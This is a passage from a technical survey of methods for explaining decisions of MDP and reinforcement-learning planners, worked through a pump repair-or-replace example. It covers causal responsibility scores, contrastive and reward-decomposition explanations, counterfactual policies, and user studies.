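$$\mathrm{rel}_V(X, s) = \max_{s' \in N_X(s)} \left| V^*(s') - V^*(s) \right|$$

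The policy-based rule counts the neighbouring states in which the best action is different:

$$\mathrm{rel}_A(X, s) = \#\{\, s' \in N_X(s) : \pi^*(s') \neq \pi^*(s) \,\}$$

Under either rule, the relevant variable is the one with the highest score.

We can try this on the pump by adding two variables to the model. An old part lowers p, the chance that a repair starts the pump, from 0.9 to 0.6. A heavy load lowers q, the chance that a started pump runs until morning, from 0.9 to 0.8. Neither affects a replacement.

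| Part and load | Q(Repair) | Q(Replace) | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, normal | 71 | 58 | Repair |
| Old, normal | 44 | 58 | Replace |
| New, heavy | 62 | 58 | Repair |
| Old, heavy | 38 | 58 | Replace |

Suppose the part is new and the load is normal. An old part would lower the value from 71 to 58 and change the action, while a heavy load would lower it to 62 without changing the action. Part age is therefore the relevant variable under both rules.

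The rules disagree when the part is new but the load is heavy. A normal load would raise the value by 9. An old part would lower it by only 4, because the owner could then choose a replacement worth 58. The utility-based rule therefore selects the load, although the planner recommends Repair under either load. Here, the policy-based rule better explains why the planner chose this action. However, it often produces ties, since many variables may have no effect on the action when they change alone.

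Elizalde and colleagues compared the computed variable with the expert's choice in 10 cases. They applied the utility-based rule first, broke ties with the policy-based rule, and matched the expert in all 10. They also found strong agreement in a later test on 30 states, where they favoured the utility-based rule because its results were more specific. The rules can evidently imitate an expert's choice of which variable to discuss, which is useful for training but doesn't test whether the model is right.

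The training study split 10 potential users with different levels of experience into two groups. Both groups practised on the simulator with the assistant, which suggested actions and pointed out errors, but only one group received explanations. When the participants later faced similar situations without the assistant, the group that had received explanations did significantly better. The sample is very small, and the expert had written the explanations, so the result doesn't show that automatically selected variables help anyone learn.

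Neither rule can select a variable that the model lacks. Reyes and colleagues describe how a sudden drop in the electrical load on the generator raises the water level in the drum, so the ordinary controller closes the feed-water valve even though the drum needs more water. They proposed adding a hidden variable for this event. Without it, an explanation has to attribute the plant's behaviour to some other variable.

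### An MDP's solution as a causal model

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) replaces these rules with a formal definition of cause. It develops a framework that first appeared in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022). The framework uses a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that compute some of them from others. The modeller places some variables in the context, where they stay fixed, and treats the rest as possible causes. For example, a house fire needs oxygen, but most people would put oxygen in the context because they don't want it listed as a cause of the fire.

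For an MDP, the causal model represents the calculation that selects the action. The event to explain is the policy's choice of action a in state s. Nashed and colleagues need two causal models to cover all possible questions.

In the first model, the rewards, the transition probabilities and the discount factor are part of the context, so the policy stays the same. The state variables determine the state, which determines the action. To test whether part age matters, the program changes the age and looks up the policy's action in the new state.

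The second model keeps only the discount factor in the context, which lets rewards and transition probabilities vary. Its equations are those of value iteration, so the program has to recompute the Q-values after each change. The analysis is exact for problems with a fixed horizon, except that continuous quantities must be divided into steps. For an infinite horizon, the result is approximate because the program stops the calculation after a chosen number of actions and removes the links that would form loops.

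The printed equation for choosing an action leaves out the immediate reward, so following it can lead to the wrong choice. If the pump's bills were due in the evening, an implementer using that equation would compare 81 with 98 and choose Replace. The full Q-value includes the immediate reward and gives the right choice.

Both models explain choices and cannot explain outcomes. They can show why the planner recommended a repair, but not why the repair failed tonight.

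### What counts as a cause

The definition comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. As the algorithm applies it, a set of variables X with actual values x is a weak cause of an event if two conditions hold:

1. X has the values x, and the event occurs.
2. There are alternative values x′, and a "witness set" W of other variables with values w, such that changing both X to x′ and W to w prevents the event. If X keeps its values x, however, the event still occurs when W or any part of it takes the values w.

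An actual cause is a weak cause that would stop being one if any part of it were removed. For a pump with a new part and a normal load, the new part is an actual cause of the advice to repair, and it needs no witness. The normal load is not a cause. A heavy load doesn't change the advice, and using an old part as the witness fails the second condition because an old part changes the advice by itself.

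Witness sets matter when changing one variable is not enough to change the recommendation. Suppose the alternative to a new part is a slightly worn one, with p = 0.8. Repair is worth 62 if only the part is worn, and also 62 if only the load is heavy. With both, it is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 54, so the recommendation changes to Replace. The policy-based rule gives each variable a score of zero, and the utility-based rule gives each a score of 9. The causal definition identifies both variables as causes, each with the other as its witness.

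The program should then print the witness as well. If the owner reads only that the planner chose Repair because the load is normal, he will wrongly expect different advice under a heavy load.

### Scoring responsibility with MeanRESP

Several variables may be causes at once, so the program has to rank them. Chockler and Halpern's basic responsibility score is 1/(1 + |W|), where |W| is the number of variables in the witness set. A new part scores 1 when the alternative is an old part, and 1/2 when the alternative is a worn part and the load has to change too.

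MeanRESP, the algorithm of Nashed and colleagues, refines this score by counting how many alternatives change the action:

1. Choose a set of variables X to test, and start with an empty witness set.
2. Go through every witness set W of the current size and every assignment of values to it. Reject an assignment if it, or any part of it, changes the action while X keeps its actual values.
3. For each remaining assignment, try every alternative value of X and add 1/|D(X)| to a total σ whenever the action changes. D(X) is the set of possible values of X.
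4. Divide σ by t, the number of witness assignments examined, and by 1 + β, where β is the size of the witness set:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma}{t\,(1+\beta)}$$

5. If ρ is zero, repeat with witness sets one variable larger. Otherwise, record X as a weak cause with score ρ.

In the original pump example, the new part's score starts at 0.5, because one of the two possible part ages changes the action. When the alternative is a worn part, the program examines two witness assignments (normal and heavy load), and only the heavy load works, so the final score is 0.5 / (2 × 2) = 0.125. The program can also test the part and the load together. One of their four combinations changes the action, so the pair scores 0.25, twice the score of either variable alone. But the pair is not an actual cause, because each variable is a weak cause by itself. A program that reported only actual causes would therefore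 omit the combination the owner most needs to know about.

The paper also gives pseudocode for two variants, which follow Halpern and Pearl's original and updated definitions. In both, the line that should count changed actions appears to count unchanged ones, so the algorithm above is safer to follow.

Scores depend heavily on which alternative values someone allows. Suppose only p and q can vary, in steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1. The advice changes for eight of the eleven values of p (0 to 0.7), so p scores 0.73. So does q, because the value of a repair depends only on the product of p and q. If a mechanic considers only values from 0.8 to 1, no change in p alone affects the advice, and p's score falls to 0.06. The algorithm gives p = 0.1 as much weight as p = 0.7, although nobody who repairs pumps would consider 0.1 plausible. A mechanic looking for errors would do better to supply a plausible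 range for each variable and rely only on scores computed within those ranges.

### State, reward, transition and value explanations

The framework produces four types of explanation, which differ in the variables they mention.

| Type | What the program varies or ranks | Example for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| State (F) | Facts about the current state, with the policy fixed | Repair, because the part is new |
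| Reward (R) | Rewards in the model | Repair, because a stopped pump does no damage |
| Transition (T) | Transition probabilities in the model | Repair, because it starts the pump 90% of the time |
| Value (V) | Future states, by their share of the expected total | Repair, because the pump will probably start tonight |

The reward type can reveal the forgotten flood, which a minimum sufficient explanation never has to mention. The advice changes to Replace once the reward for a stopped pump falls below about −76. A program that tested rewards from −100 to 100 would therefore list the reward of zero for a stopped pump among the causes, which might remind the owner that his cellar could flood.

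Nashed and colleagues give a similar example with a robot that needs regular service and can travel to several goals. When the reward for service is −1, the rewards for goals 1 and 3 both influence the robot's next move. When the reward for service is 2, the reward for goal 1 has no influence, because the robot can keep collecting the reward for service and would never go to goal 1. A designer who expected goal 1 to matter would have a reason to check the reward for service.

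Transition probabilities are harder to analyse because there are so many of them. Nashed and colleagues suggest varying the parameters of a shared rule instead of each probability separately. In a grid where a robot slips equally often everywhere, the program only needs to vary the probability of slipping. In the pump model, p is the shared parameter for all repairs of new parts.

For value explanations, the program uses a heuristic instead of the definition of cause. It searches forward through the possible future states, keeping the most influential ones at each step. One measure of influence is the probability of reaching a state multiplied by its value, as a share of the present value. After a repair, the started pump contributes 0.9 × 80 = 72 and the stalled pump contributes 0.1 × (−10) = −1, for a total of 71. The program would therefore mention the started pump.

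### Sampling errors and run times

The exact algorithm soon becomes impractical because it has to check so many combinations. The sampled version, Monte Carlo MeanRESP, tries random witness sets and alternative values. It cannot wrongly report a cause, because it reports one only after finding a change that meets the definition. It can miss a cause, but the expected probability of this is at most (1 − ρ*)ⁿ, where ρ* is the cause's true score and n is the number of samples. For the worn part, with a score of 0.125, 35 samples bring this bound below 1%.

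Accurate scores require many more samples. If k is the number of variables outside X, Nashed and colleagues derive this bound for the estimated score:

$$P\left(|\hat\rho - \rho^*| \ge \sqrt{\epsilon\rho^*}\right) \le 2e^{-\epsilon n / 3k}$$

With seven other variables and a true score of 0.5, the bound requires about 3,900 samples to give 95% confidence that the estimate is within 0.1. In the experiments, the results changed little after about 2,000 samples.

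The researchers measured run times on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with up to eight state variables, each divided into as many as 20 values. The exact algorithm slowed sharply as variables and values increased, while the sampled version remained efficient. But they timed the sampled version until its scores settled within a total of 0.01 of the exact ones, and a user without the exact scores can't tell when that happens. The test also covered only single state variables under a fixed policy. Analyzing rewards or transition probabilities requires new Q-values for each alternative, so these timings are little help in predicting how long a mechanic would wait for an analysis of p.

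### How the scores compare with Shapley values

Many programs that explain learned models use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the input variables, and a variable's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over many settings of the others. Nashed and colleagues show that responsibility is closely related to Shapley values. The responsibility score includes an effect only if the witness leaves the original action in place, and it gives less weight to larger witness sets.

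They also claim that a variable's Shapley value is never lower than its responsibility. This is false when another variable can reverse the first one's effect. Suppose a planner chooses Repair exactly when two yes-or-no variables match, and both are currently "yes". Averaging over witness sets of both sizes, the paper's formulas give each variable a responsibility of 0.3125 but a Shapley value of only 0.25. The Shapley value is lower because it subtracts effects in the opposite direction, which responsibility does not count.

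The researchers compared a Shapley method with the two variants of responsibility on 60 states in each of four environments: Lunar Lander, a taxi simulation, blackjack and highway driving. In the taxi simulation, the correlation between the two variants was only 0.39, while that between the original definition and the Shapley method was 0.71. Across the four environments, the lists of top-ranked variables differed by roughly 10 to 20%. These results don't show which method is more accurate, because there was no correct ranking to compare them with. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, likewise found that in problems with several decision-makers, the definition of cause affected how much responsibility each one received.

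Nashed and colleagues object to Shapley values for planners because there are many plausible ways to apply them to a given system, they handle dependent variables poorly, and the usual methods score only single variables. Their own results weaken the first objection, because responsibility also has several versions that give different results. The third objection is stronger, as the part and the load together show. For someone correcting an MDP, a bigger problem is probably that Shapley methods usually treat the policy as a black box, so they can show that part age affects the advice but have no access to p.

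### Alternatives that cannot occur

Nashed and colleagues criticise the power-plant rules because they may compare the current state with one that the system could never reach from it. Their own state explanations have the same problem. In one robot example, the main cause of the robot moving up is that its location is a normal one and not a service point. The program establishes this by turning the location into a service point without changing its coordinates, which is impossible on a fixed map.

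The explanation is still sensible, because the robot would stop for service if it were at a service point. Similarly, a pump with a new part won't have an old one tonight, but plenty of other pumps do, and the mechanic knows how they behave. Combinations that exist nowhere cause problems. If the model also recorded how many years ago the part was fitted, the program could test a new part fitted ten years ago. Nobody could say what the right advice would be in that case, and a learned policy might do anything. *Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead draws alternative worlds from a model that predicts future states. This should favour alternatives that could really happen, provided the predictions are good.

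### Two studies of what people prefer

Nashed and colleagues tested their explanations on people in the United States and Canada, using clips of a simulated car on a highway. In the first study, 189 participants watched three clips. After each one they ranked seven explanations by how well they would help someone understand the car. Four came from the causal framework, one for each type, and three came from earlier methods. These were the heuristic of Elizalde and colleagues, Khan's method, and a method by Wang, Pynadath and Hill that reports the likelihood of events. The ranking was:

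1. Causal explanations about the state and about future states (tied)
2. Elizalde's heuristic
3. Causal explanations about rewards and about transitions (tied)
4. Khan's method
5. Wang's method

Within each type of explanation, participants preferred the causal version to the heuristic one. The type also mattered, as participants preferred explanations from Elizalde's heuristic, which cite facts about the state, to causal explanations about rewards and transitions.

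Participants may also have preferred causal explanations partly because they gave more information. The heuristic explanation for one lane change mentioned only that the car was in the left lane, while the causal one added that a collision was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. The researchers used the same sentence template for every method, which kept differences in style from affecting the ranking but meant that participants never saw Khan's original sentences, which compared frequencies. The statistical test assumes independent responses, but each participant supplied 21 ranks, so the reported p-values (below 0.0001) probably overstate the certainty.

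The second study had 199 participants. Half the design concerned passengers who could not intervene, and half concerned drivers who could ask to take over. Each participant watched eight clips, each with one causal explanation, and rated how the explanation affected trust and understanding and whether it was necessary. The two groups differed significantly only for explanations about future states (p = 0.005). Trust and understanding were strongly correlated (0.68), and the most common answer was "somewhat agree".

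After each type of explanation, the researchers also asked the drivers whether they would take over. Drivers said they would least often after explanations about the state and most often after explanations about rewards. Taking over less often is good if the car is driving well, but the driver should take over if the car's policy is wrong. Neither study measured whether participants could recognise a bad decision or find an error in the model.

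The type of explanation participants liked most is the least specific about the numbers in the model. A pump owner would probably rather read that the planner chose Repair because the part is new than that a repair starts such a pump 90% of the time. But the first reason is true of the policy whether the correct value of p is 0.9 or 0.7, while a mechanic can dispute the 90% figure from experience.

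## Comparing the recommendation with an alternative

A pump owner who asks why the planner recommended a repair usually has an unstated alternative in mind, and the explanation depends on which one. If he expected a replacement, the answer is that a repair costs 30 less. If he expected to leave the pump stalled until morning, the answer is that a repair gives an 81% chance of a running pump, although it costs 10 more than doing nothing.

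A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this action rather than that one?" Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on explaining the behaviour of learned policies, adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule that an explanation should cite a cause that is in the history of the fact but not in the history of the foil. If the fact is a repair and the foil is a replacement, "a repair can get the pump running" is true but fails this test, because a replacement can also get the pump running, and does so more often.

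### Choosing the alternative

When nobody names a foil, the program has to pick one. The second-best action is an obvious candidate because the solver has already computed its Q-value, and that value is the closest to the recommended action's, so a small error in the model could be enough to reverse their order. But the second-best action may not interest the person asking. If the pump model distinguished repairs by brand of filter, the second-best action would probably be the same repair with another brand, and the comparison would tell an owner who was thinking of a new pump nothing about that option.

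Asking the user for a foil avoids this and may also bring in knowledge that the model lacks. For example, an owner might propose repairing the pump and replacing it only if the repair fails, a course of action that the pump model doesn't contain.

A foil can also be a whole policy, since the value of an action depends on what follows it. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) describes a method that compares a learned policy with any other policy by their expected outcomes. In a small study, 82 participants chose the more helpful explanation from each pair of examples. They preferred explanations of the policy to explanations of the next action, and preferred ample information. However, the best next action in the example was mostly obvious, so explaining it may have seemed trivial.

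The preference for more information counts against contrastive explanation, whose main advantage is that it omits whatever the two alternatives share. A later user study, *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), found that participants often preferred complete explanations, and that complete explanations of reasonable size never did worse than contrastive ones. The pump has only four reward terms, so a program could reasonably print them all, but contrastive explanations become more useful when the complete explanation is too long to read.

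A user may object to a pattern across many actions rather than to any single one. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that works well, except that it plays the same song for 10% of queries. Each choice looks reasonable, so comparing that song with the second-best one doesn't explain the repetition. They propose that the user first define a number for how strongly a policy shows the pattern, and then ask why that number is high. Their paper supplies the definition but doesn't implement a method for answering the question.

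### Splitting the difference by type of reward

Once there is a foil, a program can break down the gap between the two Q-values. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep a separate Q-value for each type of reward c and subtract them one by one:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a), \qquad \Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

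For the pump, this gives:

| Reward type | Repair | Replace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 81 | 98 | −17 |
| Cost | −10 | −40 | +30 |
| Total | 71 | 58 | +13 |

A model with ten reward types would produce ten differences, so Juozapaitis and colleagues select the most important ones. Their program first adds up the disadvantages of the recommended action. It then selects advantages, largest first, until their total exceeds that sum. Finally, to show why all of these advantages are necessary, it leaves out the smallest and finds the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs the other selected advantages.

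Suppose a larger model gave the repair advantages of 30, 12 and 2 and disadvantages of 32 and 4. The disadvantages add up to 36, so the program needs the advantages of 30 and 12 to outweigh them. Without the 12, the disadvantage of 32 alone would outweigh the 30. The explanation therefore lists 30, 12 and 32 and omits 2 and 4.

Juozapaitis and colleagues call this a minimal sufficient explanation, which is confusing because Khan's MSE works differently. Khan's program assigns the worst possible value to every term it omits and never lists disadvantages as such. Juozapaitis and colleagues use the values the agent predicted, and they point out that Khan's stricter test produces larger explanations. In the pump example, the explanation needs two items under either method. Khan's method gives the running pump and the repair bill, while reward decomposition gives the saving of 30 and the loss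 of 17. The second pair shows an owner that there is a real argument for replacement.

But a mechanic may find 17 harder to judge than 0.81, because 17 combines a difference in frequency with the value of a running pump, and he may have an opinion about only one of them. The program could print both frequencies next to the difference, along with 0.68, the threshold below which the advice changes.

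The components are only meaningful if they all describe the same policy. A planner with an explicit model can ensure this by fixing its policy and evaluating each reward type under it. Programs that learn the components from experience can end up with components that describe different policies. For example, an earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), learns each component as if its reward were the only one that mattered.

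In the pump example, suppose the owner could still buy a replacement during the night if the repair failed. The service component leaves out the price, so it would include that purchase and reach 81 + 0.1 × 98 = 90.8. The cost component would exclude the purchase and stay at −10. Their sum would be 80.8. Under the real policy, however, the owner pays for a replacement one time in ten, so the cost is −14 and the policy's value is 90.8 − 14 = 76.8.

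Juozapaitis and colleagues found the same kind of error in a small grid world. An agent trained with HRA stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its treasure component gave every move about the same value, but its gold component predicted that the agent would collect some gold before the treasure ended the game. Their own method first finds the action with the highest total value and then updates every component for that action. They prove that this converges to the correct components when the program stores the values in a table.

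The decomposition also revealed problems in Lunar Lander, the simulated spacecraft. To guide learning, the simulation's designers had added shaping rewards for things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad. Near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, these rewards accounted for almost all of the choice. In the HRA agent, Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed large positive values for rewards that could only be negative, and traced them to the numerical optimiser. An expert could easily miss either problem in a single Q-value. However, these were the researchers' own case studies and had no comparison group.

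*Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested such reward bars on non-experts, together with saliency maps, which show where an agent's attention is focused. The bars helped people understand the agent, but they can't show a reward that the modeller forgot. The pump's table has columns only for service and cost, so it omits flood damage, which is neither.

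### Trade-offs in units people can check

The value of 100 for a running pump is the modeller's number, and an owner may not know what to make of it. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, require the designer to build each cost from a quality that people can recognise. Their example is a robot that drives through a building. It should arrive quickly, avoid collisions and keep away from people's private areas. The cost of an action is a weighted sum of these qualities:

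$$C(s,a) = \sum_i k_i\, QA_i(s,a)$$

Here QA_i is the expected amount of quality i, and the weight k_i expresses how much that quality matters. The program gives the expected number of collisions and the travel time in minutes. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the program counts the places where the robot is expected to be somewhat or very intrusive.

The foils are other policies that a sensible person might prefer. For each quality, the program looks for a policy that does better on that quality and is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy improves one quality without worsening another. It finds one by solving the planning problem again with a limit θ_i on the quality to improve:

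$$\min_x \sum_{s,a} x_{sa}\, C^{(i)}(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x_{sa}\, QA_i(s,a) \le \theta_i$$

The variable x_sa is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, similar to an occupancy frequency. C^(i) is the original cost with only a small weight on quality i, so the program mainly limits losses in the other qualities. Further constraints keep the expected counts consistent with the transition probabilities. The program also allows only one action per state, because a policy that chooses actions at random is harder to describe.

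If θ_i is too close to the present value, the alternative may be only a few seconds faster, and the user learns little from the comparison. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore suggest asking for a larger improvement and treating it as a target that the program can miss at a penalty. They let the designer or the user choose the size of the improvement.

The program puts the result into a fixed template. For the pump, the output would be roughly, "I could reduce the chance of a stopped pump from 19% to 2% by replacing the pump instead. However, this would cost 30 more. I decided not to do that because the improvement in reliability is not worth the extra cost." The repair is already the cheapest option, so the program would print that no alternative costs less.

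A reviewer should question the judgement "not worth" in the last sentence of the template. Paying 30 to reduce the chance of a stopped morning by 17 in 100 is worthwhile if a stopped morning costs more than about 176. In the model, it costs 100, but an owner whose cellar would flood loses 200, so he has a good reason to reject the judgement.

### Detecting a mismatch in preferences

Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether such comparisons help people notice that a planner has the wrong priorities. They recruited 106 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 7 who gave invalid answers. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 for each second of travel time, and had to treat these as their own preferences. Participants then judged whether the robot's route was the best available under those prices. It was the best in half the scenarios, and in the rest the robot had planned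 with different weights.

The 49 participants in the control group saw the route on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other 50 saw the same information, plus one to three alternative routes with the template's text. Each participant judged three routes, which gave 297 answers.

The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. A mismatch multiplied the odds by 0.36. Sukkerd and colleagues do not print the percentages of correct answers, but their regression implies the following ones for a typical participant and question:

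| Robot's route | Without the comparison | With the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Best under the participant's prices | 68% | 89% |
| Not the best | 44% | 75% |

The paper describes people given explanations as 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but 3.8 is an odds ratio. The probability of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 1.3 when the preferences matched and 1.7 when they didn't. The effect is still large, and it is much better evidence than a trust rating because every question had a right answer.

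Average confidence was about 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4 without explanations, and explanations raised it by 0.42. A mismatch had almost no effect on confidence, so participants who faced a mismatched route without explanations were about as confident as everyone else, even though they were wrong more often than right. A combined score from −4 to 4 rewarded confidence in correct answers and penalised it in wrong ones. Explanations raised this score by 1.72, so the extra confidence was mostly justified.

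The result applies to errors in the weights, since the robot's predictions of time and collisions were correct in every scenario. Participants could work out the cost of each listed alternative with a calculator. If the robot had underestimated collisions, the same error would have affected the figures for both the recommended route and the alternative. A reviewer could also be misled when none of the listed routes is better, because the program searches for an improvement in one quality at a time and may miss a route that the user would prefer. The task is probably harder outside the experiment, where users don't have an exact price for every second.

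### The smallest change that meets a requirement

A reviewer may have a requirement instead of an alternative policy. He might accept a repair only if the pump has at most a 10% chance of being stopped in the morning, for example. Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes*, start with a policy σ that reaches some undesired state t too often and search for the closest policy that keeps the probability within a limit γ:

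$$\min_{\sigma'} d(\sigma, \sigma') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\nolimits_{\sigma'}(s_0, t) \le \gamma$$

These policies can choose actions at random. The distance d combines the number of states where the policy changes, the average size of the change over all states, and the largest change in any state.

Kobialka and colleagues illustrate this with a bank customer who applies for a loan but gives up easily. The customer ends up without a loan with probability 0.411 and wants to reduce this to 0.2. The program changes one decision, recommending that when the bank asks the customer to rework the application, the customer resubmit it 86% of the time instead of 30%. This lowers the probability to about 0.198.

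The largest change is therefore 0.56, but the average over the four states where the customer decides is only 0.14. The average alone would make the change look minor, so Kobialka and colleagues recommend looking at all three measures. They also show that the optimisation problem is generally nonconvex, which makes an efficient general method unlikely, although they report solving models with thousands of states.

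For the pump, the smallest change that meets the 10% limit is to replace it with probability 0.53 and repair it otherwise. This might suit a company with hundreds of pumps, but it is of little use to someone with one stalled pump, who must either replace it or repair it. The change also lowers the expected value from 71 to about 64. The method finds a nearby policy that satisfies the requirement but does not assess whether the requirement is worth the loss in expected value. It is most useful for finding the decision that matters, such as the resubmission, and the reviewer can then examine the costs separately. Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025), in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, change the planning problem itself, which helps when no available plan can meet the requirement.

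### A path drawn by the user

In a search-and-rescue task, a natural way for a user to object to the planner's route is to draw another. In *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024) turn the drawing into a sequence of actions and compare it with the planner's policy. The problem is a POMDP because the missing person's location is uncertain. For each policy, the program computes the expected discounted count of each reward feature, averaged over the possible locations. The policy's value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its feature's weight.

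In one example, finding the person is worth 500 and visiting a particular cell of the map is worth 3. The planner's policy has an expected frequency of 0.731 for finding the person and 0.036 for visiting the cell. For the user's path, these frequencies are 0.296 and 0.684. The user's path visits the cell far more often, but multiplying each frequency by its value and adding the results gives it a total of about 150, compared with 366 for the planner's policy.

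The same example shows why a user might object. In the run the user saw, both routes would have found the person, but his would have scored 334 and the planner's 270. He drew his route after learning where the person was, which the planner could not have known. Comparing the routes' average scores over all possible locations removes this advantage of hindsight.

The comparison is also unfair to the user because the planner's policy reacts to what the robot observes, while the program treats the drawn path as fixed. A real rescuer would turn towards a sighting. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which can reverse the result, as the pump example shows. Suppose the owner proposes to repair the pump and then replace it. As a fixed sequence, this always costs 50 and is worth 98 − 50 = 48, less than the planner's 71. If he means to replace the pump only when the repair fails, his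 plan is worth 76.8, more than the recommendation. A program that evaluated his plan as a fixed sequence would reject a useful correction to the list of actions.

### What would have happened last night

After a bad outcome, people often ask whether the alternative would have worked on that occasion. Suppose the owner replaced the pump and found the new one stopped in the morning. The model gives a repaired pump an 81% chance of running, but that is an average over all nights, and this night was unusual. Whether a repair would have worked depends on why the new pump stopped. A power cut would have stopped a repaired pump too, but a manufacturing defect in the new pump would not have affected the old one.

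For each night, we can ask what would happen after a repair and what would happen after a replacement. That gives four kinds of night. The table shows two ways of distributing them that both fit the model:

| Kind of night | If power cuts stop new pumps | If defects stop new pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Either pump would run | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Only a repaired pump would run | 0 | 0.02 |
| Only a new pump would run | 0.17 | 0.19 |
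| Neither would run | 0.02 | 0 |

In both columns, a repaired pump runs with probability 0.81 and a new one with probability 0.98. No amount of data on repairs and replacements is enough to distinguish the columns, because nobody can do both to the same pump on the same night. But on the 2% of nights when a new pump stops, a repair would never have worked in the first column and would always have worked in the second.

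Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, make this argument for MDPs in general. They write the next state as a function of the present state, the action and an unobserved variable U that accounts for all the randomness. To answer a question about a past run, the program finds the values of U that fit what happened, changes the action and recomputes the next state with those values. The transition probabilities only partly determine the distribution of U, so the answer is usually a range.

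Earlier methods gave a single answer by assuming a particular causal model. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) describes a method that finds the best alternative to a recorded run that changes at most k actions. It uses the Gumbel-max model, which adds a random number to the logarithm of each next state's probability and selects the state with the largest total. The method computes the counterfactual by reusing random numbers that fit the recorded outcome. The model is convenient, but a reviewer has no particular reason to believe that pumps follow it.

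Lally and colleagues instead compute the lowest and highest probabilities over all compatible causal models. These ranges can run from 0 to 1 and become useless over several steps, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions. Counterfactual stability rules out a different outcome unless the new action increases that outcome's probability relative to the observed outcome's. Under counterfactual monotonicity, observing an outcome cannot lower its probability under another action, and not observing a possible outcome cannot raise that outcome's probability. In their toy example, one transition has an ordinary probability of 0.6. Its range is 0 to 1 without the assumptions and narrows to exactly 0.6 with them, while the Gumbel-max model gives 0.65.

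These assumptions alone can decide the answer. If the pump's morning state records only whether it is running, a repair makes a stopped pump more likely than a replacement does. Stability then implies that a repair would also have failed last night, as in the power-cut column. If the cause was a defect, that answer is wrong. The pump model records the bill in the morning, so its morning states also differ by cost. A repair and a replacement then have no outcome in common, stability has no effect, and the range is 0 to 1 again. A reviewer who gets a precise answer should find out how much of it comes from the state definitions.

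Some questions have narrower answers, even without extra assumptions. If the owner repaired the pump and it stopped, the probability that a new one would have run is between 0.89 and 1. He may well regret the repair, but one failure is very little evidence of an error, because the recommendation already accounted for a 19 in 100 chance that a repaired pump would stop.

Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that over a long run the alternative path can move so far from the recorded one that the record no longer influences it. From then on, the program makes an ordinary prediction, but the reader may think it still describes that particular patient or pump.

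The ranges above also assume that the transition probabilities are exact. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) followed up their earlier work with *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, which replaces each estimated probability with a confidence interval. Their program looks for the fewest changed actions that would have raised the expected reward above a chosen threshold, even in the worst case that the intervals and the causal assumptions allow. In one recorded run through a grid with a fire, changing one action avoided the fire on most paths, but no path reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60% of the paths reached it.

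The Gumbel-max method often reported too few changes. In a simulated frozen lake, its policies had an average worst-case reward of −4.8, compared with 34.6 for the robust method and 34.7 for a version given the exact probabilities. This comparison favours the robust method, which is designed to optimise the worst case. The researchers also estimated the probabilities from 100,000 simulated runs, far more than most workshops could record.

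The intervals are useful even to a reviewer with no past run to examine. If the workshop log shows 9 successful repairs in 10, a 95% interval for p extends from about 0.55 to nearly 1. At the lower end, Repair is worth about 40, so Replace could still be better. With 900 successes in 1,000, the lower end is about 0.88, and Repair is worth about 69 there, still well above 58.

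## Reviewing a whole policy for unexpected decisions

Each explanation so far covers a single decision. Explaining the decisions in all 117.4 million states of Khan's course-advising model would take nearly four years at about a second each. Reading a random sample doesn't help much either, because if the planner gives bad advice in one state out of 10,000, a reviewer who reads 300 explanations has a 97% chance of seeing no bad advice.

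Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, note that a supervisor can't tell from an explanation of one state what the system will do next. A reviewer can instead work from a summary of the whole policy, but has to consider its fidelity (how closely it matches the policy), because the summary may leave out the part that contains an error.

### Graphs of abstract states

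Topin and Veloso summarise a policy as a graph. Each node, or abstract state, represents a group of states that the policy treats alike. Each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another. The algorithm needs recorded transitions and the policy's value function V:

1. Discard the transitions in which the recorded action differs from the one the policy would now choose.
2. Group the remaining states by action.
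3. In each group, compute the importance of every yes-or-no feature f:

$$I_f = (q_{f0} - q_{f1})\sqrt{p_{f0}\,p_{f1}}$$

4. Take the feature with the largest importance (ignoring the sign) and split its group in two by that feature. Repeat until no importance exceeds a limit ε.
5. For each arrow, compute the share of the first group's transitions that lead to the second group.

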